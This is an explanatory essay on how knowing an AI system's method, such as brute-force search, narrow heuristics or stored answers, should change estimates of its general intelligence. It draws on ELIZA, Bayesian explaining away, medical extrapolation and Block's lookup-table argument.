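# How knowledge of a system's method should affect judgments of its general intelligence

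## The question, and the terms it needs

People usually judge a machine's intelligence by what it does, such as winning games, answering questions or proving theorems. Many lower their estimate when they learn how it does these things, for instance by trying millions of possibilities or retrieving answers it already had in memory. Computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed for more than sixty years about when the lower estimate is better.

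In *ELIZA*, the paper that introduced his early program for typed conversation, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that once someone explains a program's workings in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curio instead of as intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped his readers would reassess ELIZA in the same way, and added that few programs had ever needed it more.

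*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) finds an earlier version of this idea in Weizenbaum's 1962 magazine article about a program for the board game gomoku. Weizenbaum credited the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. On Minsky's account, behaviour seems intelligent to an observer who cannot see how it comes about, and "merely mechanical" once the same observer understands it. Weizenbaum sourly joked that one could score an AI program's author by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time they stayed fooled, and that the highest IQs would go to programs so tangled that their own authors had lost track of them. If "intelligent" only means "not yet understood", the word describes the observer's ignorance, and nothing that people fully understood could be called intelligent.

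Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a similar observation about far stronger systems in a Mastodon post in December 2025. He doubted that current tools were close to genuine artificial general intelligence, and suggested that they were approaching something weaker, "artificial general cleverness", which he defined as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. Those means might involve chance or brute computation, be impossible to interpret, or trace back to similar tricks in the training data. Tao did not count this as true intelligence, though he thought the success rate could be respectable, especially where a strict checking procedure filters out bad attempts. He compared the mix of admiration and disappointment that such tools can produce to learning how a magician did a trick, after which awe may fade or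 turn into "technical respect".

The tools have improved a great deal since that post. On 1 December, Tao told a subcommittee of the US Congress that AI agents had solved many long-standing open problems in mathematics, often when run by people with little expertise (*Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, 2026).

An explanation does not always make a result less impressive. When OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated solutions in October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer found a favourite device of his own in two of them. The device replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a very different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of first responses, Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that one trick had worked for two problems so far apart. Tao's reasons for withholding the word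 "intelligence" include a trick having a known source, but Sauer knew this trick was his own and came away more impressed. However, he had recognised an idea in a finished proof, which is only a clue to the process that found it.

### Three separate questions

Someone who thinks less of a system after learning its method may be answering any of these:

1. Is intelligence partly a matter of how a system produces its behaviour, or only of the behaviour itself?
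2. Does knowing the method help to predict where the system will succeed or fail on tasks that nobody has yet given it?
3. Does the method show that the test was a poor one, which a system could pass without the ability it was meant to measure?

The question about the nature of intelligence is philosophical. Someone who thinks that method is part of intelligence can rate a system lower even if it never fails at anything, and further successes need not change their mind. The question about untried tasks is empirical, and can be tested by predicting how the system will do on a task and then setting it. The question about the test concerns evidence already gathered, and it is easy to infer too much from the answer. If an examiner finds that a student had the answer sheet, the mark is void, but the student may still know the subject. The examiner knows no more about the student's ability than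 she did before the exam, so she needs some further reason to expect the student to fail the next one.

The three questions look like one in ELIZA's case, because all three answers are unfavorable. The program scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one, fits the sentence to one of that keyword's templates, and builds a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it can match "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and put a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. The rules work the same way whatever the words between "you" and "me" mean, so anyone who ties intelligence to understanding will conclude that ELIZA has no intelligence. We can also predict from the rules that ELIZA will be useless to someone who wants information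 about boats.

The test was also weak for a reason Weizenbaum gave. He had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the background knowledge and insight but credits the therapist with them.

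For other systems, the answers differ. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The complaint about a poor test hardly applies here, because nobody could have leaked a proof that did not yet exist, and a proof checker accepts valid steps wherever they come from. One can still ask whether the process that found the proof amounts to intelligence, and whether it would do well outside mathematics.

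Another objection, often confused with these, is about what mathematics is for. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that the Navier–Stokes result is so far an answer and not a solution, because mathematicians want to understand a proof and build on it, as well as be certain that it is correct. Someone could accept this and still think the system highly intelligent, just as one can think a lecturer brilliant but impossible to follow.

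Forecasts depend on the answers. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argues that whether language models reason or only produce text that looks like reasoning affects what people can trust them to do and how closely to supervise them. Fair comparison also depends on the answers, since two systems, or a system and a person, may reach the same score by methods that would perform very differently on the next task.

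### Performance, competence and general capability

A system's mechanism, or method, is the process inside it that turns an input into an output. Performance is how well its observed behaviour meets the standard of a task. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under good conditions. Performance does not always reflect competence, since a student can perform well by copying the answers without being competent, or be competent but perform badly because of nerves.

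The distinction comes from linguistics and psychology, where competence usually means the knowledge behind a skill. To avoid the objection that machines do not know anything, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, speak of a computational capacity instead. This report uses competence in that sense. They also complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, readily suspecting that a model with a good score lacks competence but seldom that a competent model has scored badly.

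A machine, like the nervous student, can fail a test of something it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental language model whose designers could vary how many rounds of internal computation it ran before answering. One of its tasks was to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds the model favoured the word "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few rounds would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

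Whoever applies the definition must decide which conditions count as good. Given unlimited time, a program that generated every possible string of symbols and ran each one through a proof checker would find a proof of any theorem that has one. Most people would not call it a competent mathematician. They would say that unlimited time is too generous a condition, and they would then have to decide how much time is fair.

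General capability is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not built or trained for. People usually take it as evidence of general intelligence, but they dispute whether general intelligence is anything more than that. Generalisation is a related but narrower ability to succeed on inputs that differ from those used in training or design. Suppose one program has stored the answers to a thousand sums, while another adds column by column and carries the digits. Both give the same answers to those thousand sums, but only the second will get a new sum right. The second program generalises across addition, yet it has almost no general capability.

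A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but not all, so it falls between a stored answer and a fully reliable procedure. Weizenbaum's paper describes a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" This works for "I am very unhappy these days", but it turns "I am from Leeds" into "How long have you been from Leeds?", which a therapist would not ask. Heuristics can also guide a search by suggesting which candidates to try first.

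### Brute force and narrowness

The two most common complaints about a system's method are that it is brute force and that it is narrow. A method is brute force if it tries very many candidates with little selection among them, and narrow if it works only on one task or one restricted family of inputs. Either can occur without the other.

The bombe, the machine Alan Turing's team built to break enemy ciphers in the Second World War, had both properties. It searched a huge number of possible keys for the one that would decrypt the day's messages, and it was wired to do only that job. Shrager points out that it tried the most probable keys first, so its search was not entirely brute force. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a more familiar example of the same combination.

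ELIZA was narrow and used hardly any brute force. Its keywords were meant to limit how many templates it had to try on a sentence. Weizenbaum kept the script of keywords and rules separate from the program, and by 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. But the only serious scripts imitated therapists of a single school, and a person would have had to write a new script for each new kind of conversation.

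Tao's description of AI in mathematics in the spring of 2026 gives an example of brute force with breadth. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In systematic studies, however, a tool's success rate on any given problem was only 1% or 2%. People made up for this by running the tools on every problem and keeping the successes. Tao compared the tools to machines that jump at cliffs in the dark, fail, and jump again, and he called the procedure brute force. The term is a little loose, because only the repetition was brute force, and each attempt used techniques already known to work elsewhere. The figures are also out of date. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* says that AI could clearly solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics from around the middle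 of May. Still, brute force and breadth can occur together, and the theoretical extreme is AIXI, an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and that no actual computer could run.

Patel also asked Tao for an example of intelligence that is not just cleverness, and Tao described a general method that does not rely on brute force. Two mathematicians start on a problem that neither can solve. One has an idea, they test it, it fails, and they use the failure to revise it. Over time they learn what works and what does not. They try few ideas, and each one depends on what went wrong with the last. The same method would help them repair an engine or plan a campaign.

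Much of the confusion about method comes from treating brute force and narrowness as a single fault. Tao's phrase separates them, since the cleverness is general even where its means are brute. A person who dismisses a chess computer as "just brute force" usually means that it can only play chess, and that limit, whatever its cause, is what counts against its general capability. A search does need a way to tell good candidates from bad, which may limit where it works. Such a test exists for cipher keys, which either open the message or don't, and for proofs, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. In a talk at Harvard in November 2026, reported in FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, Tao said that mathematics is "almost the easiest task for AI to do" and that AI still cannot write a good textbook.

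## How learning the method changes a probability estimate

If an examiner discovers that a student had the answer sheet, her estimate of the student's ability should return to what it was before the exam. A small calculation shows why, and why the same can hold for a machine. Under different assumptions, the calculation also shows when an observer should keep some of the increase in her estimate of a system, and when she should lower it below its starting point.

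### One pass with two possible causes

Suppose a system passes a test. It may have general capability (G), a narrow method (N) that suits this test, or both. Before the test, an observer gives G a probability of 0.2 and N a probability of 0.3. She treats them as independent, so learning whether the system has one would not change her estimate of the other. A system with G, N or both passes with probability 0.9, and a system with neither passes by luck with probability 0.01. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning works the same way with others.

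| The system has | Probability before the test | Chance of a pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and N | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| G only | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| N only | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.0056 |

The products add up to 0.4016, the overall probability of a pass. The rows with G contribute 0.18 of this, so a pass raises the probability of G from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.4016, or about 0.45. It also raises the probability of N from 0.3 to about 0.67.

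The observer then learns that the system has N. Only the rows with N remain, and their products are 0.054 and 0.216. G's share of their total is 0.054 / 0.27, or 0.2, the same as its starting value.

Probability theorists call this pattern explaining away. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe it as reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give the example of a farm with an extremely good crop. The crop suggests that the farmer used an efficient fertilizer in the spring. News that the weather was superb all season makes the fertilizer less likely again, but only because it removes the crop as a reason to suspect it, not because good weather is itself evidence against fertilizer.

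In the same way, finding N cancels the evidence for G without counting against G. A system with N passes nine times in ten whether or not it also has G, so its result is not evidence for or against G. If the system had failed, the probability of G would have dropped to 0.03, and finding N would then have raised it back to 0.2.

If investigators look for N and rule it out, the probability of G rises to about 0.96. The observer's earlier estimate of 0.45 is an average of 0.2 and 0.96, weighted by how likely she thought each result was. She therefore cannot expect an inspection to lower her estimate on average. If she knows that her estimate will fall whatever the investigators find, it is already too high and she should lower it now. This is a problem for the reaction Weizenbaum described, in which any plain explanation of a program makes its magic crumble. Some explanations ought to raise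 the estimate, if only by ruling out a simpler one.

The evidence for a narrow method is often only suggestive. If a clue raises the probability of N to 0.9 and has no other bearing on G, the estimate of G falls to about 0.28, most of the way back to 0.2.

People do not follow this arithmetic closely. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, asked volunteers to imagine an island where several kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. Learning that a patient with the fever had an infected bite from one kind makes a bite from another kind less likely. Cruz and colleagues report that people in such experiments tend to adjust in the right direction, but by less than the probabilities require. If that carried over to machines, people who learned that a system used a narrow method would still think too highly of it, whereas the usual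 complaint is that they think too little of it. The result may not carry over, because people probably have stronger feelings about machine intelligence than about mosquito bites.

### When general capability and the narrow method are linked

A system that learns widely may build special procedures for tasks it meets often, much as people who understand multiplication still memorize their times tables, so it is often wrong to assume that N is independent of G. Suppose that N has probability 0.6 in systems with G and 0.225 in systems without it. The overall probability of N is still 0.3, but now 0.12 of that comes from systems with G. A pass raises the probability of G to about 0.52, and finding N lowers it to 0.12 / 0.3, or 0.40, which is still twice the observer's starting estimate of 0.2.

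In other cases, designers write a narrow method because they have no general system that can do the job. Suppose N has probability 0.1 in systems with G and 0.35 in systems without it. A pass then raises the probability of G to about 0.41, and finding N lowers it to 0.02 / 0.3, or about 0.07, so the discovery counts against G in this case.

| Assumption about N | G after a pass | G after a pass, N found | G after a pass, N ruled out |
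|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of G | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Commoner with G | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Commoner without G | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

In every row, the figure for "N found" is the share of systems with N that also have G, so the pass no longer affects the estimate. Two people may therefore agree completely about a system's method but disagree about how far to mark the system down, because they disagree about what sort of system usually has such a method. The method's origin is relevant here, since about 0.07 seems right if an engineer wrote the routine by hand, whereas 0.40 is more plausible if the routine formed by itself during broad training.

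If the link between G and N is strong enough, the drop almost disappears. When N has probability 0.9 in systems with G and 0.15 in the rest, finding N lowers the probability of G only from 0.61 to 0.60. Cruz and colleagues point out that the probability can even rise. If two kinds of mosquito rarely bite but nearly always bite together, evidence of a bite from one can make a bite from the other more likely.

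The size of the change also depends on how much the narrow method could have achieved by itself. Suppose that G and N are independent again, but that a system with N alone passes only three times in ten. A pass then raises the probability of G to 0.70, and finding N lowers it to 0.43, which is still more than double the starting probability. A critic who discounts a system's score because it had a trick available therefore also has to estimate what the trick would have scored by itself.

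Some tests are so hard that a system usually needs both G and N to pass. Suppose a system passes with probability 0.9 if it has both, 0.05 if it has only one, and 0.01 if it has neither. Learning that a system that passed has N then raises the probability that it has G from 0.78 to 0.82, because a system with only N would probably have failed. Wellman and Henrion identified the property that determines whether explaining away or its opposite occurs, and called it product synergy. For two independent causes, it depends on two products. The first is the chance of passing with both causes times the chance with neither, and the second is the chance with G alone times the chance with N alone. Explaining away occurs if the first product is smaller. In the original example, the first is 0.009 and the second is 0.81. In the very hard test, they are 0.009 and 0.0025, so learning that the system has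 N makes G more likely.

Druzdzel and Henrion found that a third cause, which nobody has checked, can also reverse the inference. Their figures fit an exam graded by either a lenient or a strict marker. The lenient marker passes 99% of candidates with both G and N, 80% of those with only one and 60% of those with neither. The strict marker passes 99%, 20% and none of the same groups. If the observer knows which marker graded the exam, finding N lowers the probability of G in either case. If she thinks the two markers equally likely, and starts from the same 0.2 and 0.3 as before, finding N raises the probability of G slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33. This happens because N helps to explain the pass, which makes lenient marking less likely, and a strict marker seldom passes a candidate who has N alone, so the candidate is more likely to have G as well. An observer who knows the method but not the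 grading can therefore get even the direction of the change wrong.

### What the discovery does to the test

Finding a narrow method also makes a pass weaker evidence that other systems have G. Suppose everyone had believed that only systems with G could pass, apart from an occasional lucky pass. A pass would then have raised the probability of G from 0.2 to 0.96. Once people learn that three systems in ten have a narrow method, a pass by a system that nobody has inspected raises the probability only to 0.45, because a pass is now about three times as likely with G as without it, down from 90 times. If the method spreads to eight systems in ten, a pass raises the probability only to 0.24.

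Learning the method can change the estimate of a system's general intelligence and the estimate of a test's reliability by very different amounts. Suppose inspectors find that a system used a narrow method on a test, but there is plenty of other evidence that it has general capability. They will hardly change their minds about the system, but they should trust the test much less, because someone can copy the method into a system with no other capabilities. The stolen answer sheet has the opposite effect. It greatly lowers the estimate of the test-taker's ability, but the exam will work as well as before once the examiner writes new questions.

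Learning how a system passed a test should lower our estimate of an earlier candidate's intelligence only if that candidate could have used the same method. If the method needs computers that did not exist at the time, or answers that nobody had yet published, the earlier pass is as strong evidence as it was before. People cannot use a chess program's method either, so chess could become a weaker test of machines while a human grandmaster remained as impressive as before.

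When a new system passes, the observer has to judge whether it is likely to share the old one's method. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers who study the insides of language models have no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. Trott suggests that two models might have "the same" mechanism in several ways. Parts of each might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar places, connect to similar neighbours or have similar numerical settings. A finding may carry over in only some of these respects.

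Trott tested this on attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to draw on. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment in models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting points. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, though earlier and more strongly in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. The models were small, with similar designs and the same training data, and the mechanism was very simple. The result is a fair reason to expect a method found in one model to appear in a near copy, but a much weaker reason to expect it in a competitor's model with a different design.

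### When scores make the method irrelevant

A single pass is weak evidence, so learning a system's method can greatly change what we conclude from it. The method matters less when we have a long record of scores. Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 tasks at random from a large pool, and a system gets 900 right. The chance that it will get the next task from that pool right is about 90%, give or take two percentage points, and this hardly depends on how the system works. Even if it only looks up stored answers, it evidently has answers to about nine-tenths of the pool.

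In such a case, philosophers say that the scores screen off the method, meaning that anyone who knows the scores learns almost nothing more about the question from the method. This holds only if the sample is representative. If the system's builders saw the 1,000 tasks in advance, the score measures performance on those tasks rather than on the pool, so the method again provides useful evidence.

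Also, the 90% is a direct estimate only for further tasks of the same kind. For different tasks, an observer has to ask whether whatever produced the score will still work. An observer who knows only the score can do little more than guess that the new tasks resemble the old ones. Knowing that the system looks up stored answers lets the observer ask whether anyone has stored answers to the new tasks.

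Research on language models supports this distinction between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. One of their five tasks asked whether an item's price lay between two limits. The models' accuracy fell when the researchers made inputs unfamiliar by changing details that should not matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

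The simplest way to predict whether a model's answer is correct is to use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer. Huang and colleagues also used knowledge of the mechanism. They started from the intermediate results that a model computes when it solves familiar examples correctly, such as whether a price is above a lower limit. For each new question, they copied the corresponding part of the model's internal state into a run on a familiar question and checked whether the output changed as it should. If it did, the model was probably solving the new question the same way it had solved the familiar ones.

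Methods based on the mechanism predicted correctness about as well as confidence did on familiar inputs, or slightly better, and did significantly better than the alternatives on unfamiliar ones. The strongest method improved the average score, which measures how reliably a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods. However, the unfamiliar inputs still belonged to a known task, and the researchers could look inside the model as it worked on each one. Predicting whether a chess program could learn to run a hospital is much harder, and the person making the prediction usually has only a rough description of the program's method.

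### Why mechanisms help with untried cases

Doctors have faced this problem for longer, because they must constantly apply results from the patients or animals in a study to other patients. Philosophers of medicine have argued about how much knowing the mechanisms helps.

Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that researchers in these sciences normally need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism connecting cause and effect to establish a causal claim. A correlation alone might instead be due to chance, bias or a hidden common cause. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, but evidence for a mechanism was weak. The International Agency for Research on Cancer considered chance or bias the most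 likely explanation, and did not treat phones as an established cause. A test score resembles such a correlation, because general capability would explain it, but other things might too.

The main criticism is that people can have excellent evidence for a cause without knowing how it works. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, gives two examples. John Snow linked cholera to the water supply, and Ignaz Semmelweis linked deaths from childbed fever to the unwashed hands of medical students. Their contemporaries resisted both claims, largely because neither man could offer a plausible mechanism, and people died as a result. Broadbent argues that if a known mechanism were necessary and nobody had ever discovered germs, it would still be rational to dismiss Semmelweis today, however much evidence showed that disinfecting hands saves lives.

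Williamson replies to readings of this kind that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This answers much of the objection but also weakens the requirement, since a large and careful trial may be enough to show that some mechanism is at work. The two sides agree on a point that is more useful for judging machines. Broadbent grants that generalising is typically safer when the mechanism is known, because people can then tell which differences between cases matter. Knowing how paracetamol relieves pain, for instance, helps people predict when it will work. Similarly, good scores can establish that an AI system does well on one kind of task before anyone understands how, but knowing its method becomes important when people want to draw conclusions about other kinds.

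Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about how to extrapolate a result from one case to another. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott explains that Steel rejects simply assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. That policy makes extrapolation easiest where people know least. The obvious improvement is to check that the same mechanism operates in the new case, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers who already know enough about the new case to be sure the mechanism is the same may not need to extrapolate.

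Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but, as far as experiments showed, not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to see which animal was the better guide, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Steel concluded that rats were the better model for humans.

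Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, object that this does not escape the circle. The comparison needed evidence from humans, and they argue that this evidence makes the rat studies redundant. Williamson answers that evidence from humans may establish that a mechanism is similar without establishing the effect itself. There were no studies of cancer in people exposed to the chemical benzo[a]pyrene, but the cancer agency classed it as a human carcinogen because there were good animal studies and good evidence that the mechanism is similar in humans. The agency declined to extrapolate to humans from the finding that d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have. Williamson seems right about these cases, since neither animal studies nor human biology would have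 settled them alone.

Howick and colleagues make the stronger objection that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because extra heartbeats seemed to lead to sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody had suspected.

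The circle is often a smaller problem for AI systems than in medicine, because researchers can usually test a machine on the new task directly, whereas they cannot give people a suspected poison. They have to extrapolate when the task is dangerous or expensive to try, or does not exist yet.

Incomplete knowledge of the method is as serious a problem for machines as for drugs. An observer who finds a narrow method and predicts failure on new tasks is assuming that the system has no other way of doing them. Finding one method does not establish this, because the assumption concerns everything else in the system. If the whole program is a few pages of rules, as ELIZA was, she can read it to check for other methods. She usually cannot do this with a large neural network, so she has to estimate how often systems with that method also have general capability.

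## Machines that only look up stored answers

An observer who finds one method in a system can seldom be sure that it has no others. The philosopher Ned Block removed this doubt by imagining a machine whose entire method is known. It only looks up stored answers, yet it converses as well as a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used the machine to argue that no amount of good behaviour guarantees intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched the idea in 1956, as Shieber notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

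Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument is therefore about what intelligence is. He does not predict any failure, because he designs the machine never to fail within its time limit.

### Block's machine

Block criticised the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first revised the test so that his objection would not depend on its weak points. Human judges can be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against an intelligent machine with an odd style. A system may also pass by luck, or fail because it does not want to pass. Block therefore supposed that someone had defined a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. He then considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to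 anything that anyone might type. Because this view refers to a capacity, it counts a paralysed person as intelligent but excludes a machine that hits the right keys by chance.

Block's machine has the capacity by construction. Consider every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of such strings is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers lists all the strings that read as conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record the list on tape, and the machine then works as follows:

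1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge replies with C. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is up.

A tidier version stores the conversations as a tree. The programmers write one reply to each sentence the judge might open with, then one to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. The machine only has to follow the branch that matches what the judge types.

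Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say which of them thought of it. He concludes in favour of psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. In his view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

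Psychologism does not require all intelligent systems to work the same way, and Block rules out only one kind of processing. He imagines that people meet Martians, trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films, and only later discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. The difference is like one between two engineering designs for drawing inferences from English sentences. One designer might write rules that apply to English directly, while another might first translate the sentences into a logical language, which takes extra work but makes the rules simpler. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference.

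He also does not claim that a machine can only display its builders' intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents.

### Jones and the two grandmasters

Some readers will feel that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processes. He answers with a story that the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Using a trick he read about in a comic book, Jones plays two of the world's best chess players at once, taking Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first player's moves in his game against the second, and the second's replies in his game against the first. The two games are identical, so Jones is certain to win one and lose the other, or to draw both.

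Anyone who saw only the games would think Jones a genius. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for such cases. To the extent that a performance merely echoes someone else's intelligence, it is misleading evidence of the performer's own. The two games don't show whether Jones is a strong player or a beginner, just as answers copied from a stolen sheet don't show how much the test-taker knows.

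The story therefore supports only a return to the starting estimate. To show that his machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, Block needs a further argument, which he gives in a footnote. He writes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers' intelligence behind them. In his view, it lacks intelligence because its processing is of the most elementary kind. Block admits that he cannot say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires, but he argues that he does not need to. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject the definition without having a better one. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the machine obviously mindless, but some of Block's critics do not find it obvious.

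### The size of the table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself estimated how many strings it would have to store. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had put the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about 10³⁰. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

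He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception would refute such a claim, just as one conceivable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor". The view also fails as a law of psychology, because the machine need not break any laws of human psychology even if it would break the laws of physics.

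This seems right as a point about definitions, but most people who test a machine are looking for evidence of intelligence rather than trying to define it. Evidence only has to be reliable in cases that might actually arise. Banks still trust signatures even though a forger with unlimited time and skill could copy any of them. Turing may have wanted his test to be reliable only in this sense. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who find no sign in Turing's writings that he meant the test to hold in all possible worlds as well as the actual one.

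Another reply to Block builds the size limit into the definition of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed him on this at a conference in 1978. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid the exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work, say by ten. One could then define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion, which would exclude the table.

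Block points out that anyone who accepts this amendment now agrees with him, because it sets a condition on the processing as well as the behaviour. He then raises a problem for each of two readings of "avert". If it means postponing the explosion for long enough to finish the task, his machine, or some more efficient variant of it, may qualify, because it might postpone the explosion for long enough to pass a reasonable test. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our minds may use methods that would explode on longer tasks but work well enough on the ones we meet.

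He also doubts that the amendment would exclude every mindless system. Suppose a computer had a complete description of the particles in your body and calculated how they would move, including those in your fingers as you type. Simulating a second hour would mean solving the same equations again, without a combinatorial explosion. Block thought that this computer was arguably unintelligent too. That is much harder to accept than his judgment that the lookup table is unintelligent, because the computer simulates every process in your brain. Shieber reports that Block has since said that the passage goes too far.

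In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson grants that the table works but objects that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Anyone using the table to argue that no computer could converse intelligently would have to defend a much stronger claim, that every program able to pass the test is exponentially inefficient and the table is essentially the best one can do. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that nobody can currently prove this claim. There is also reason to doubt it, because people hold long conversations using brains that weigh less than two kilograms. If a program could imitate a brain with reasonable resources, the claim would be false.

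Block argued only that one possible program would converse without intelligence, not that all programs would. Aaronson's point is still useful against people who assume that any computer must work like the lookup table.

Aaronson's use of "growth" also raises a difficulty, because people can only converse for so long and it is unclear whether a test of unlimited length makes sense. He answers that, to whatever extent it does, what matters is whether the resources needed to pass grow exponentially or much more slowly. When critics object that Block's machine works only if the test's length is known in advance, Block similarly points out that no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either.

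### How long a table could last

Shieber concedes Block's point that no conversation could logically prove that a system is not a lookup table. He then asks how much would have to change for a test to show this beyond any practical doubt. Under his amended criterion, a system counts as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He considers this condition principled because needing that much storage is what it means to have memorised all the answers.

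A judge who sees only typed replies cannot measure the storage directly, but she can work it out in two stages. First, she chooses conversations at random and counts how many the system handles. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 random darts hit red, red probably covers more than half the board. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it will handle three-quarters of *k* random ones is below *e*^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

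This stage is necessary because the answers to the questions a judge actually asks take up very little storage. The storage becomes enormous only if the system could also have answered the other questions she might have asked.

The judge then works out how much a table would have to hold. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each character, given the text before it, is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. There are therefore roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters, and each additional character doubles the size of the table. A store of *S* bits can thus cover conversations of only about log₂ *S* characters.

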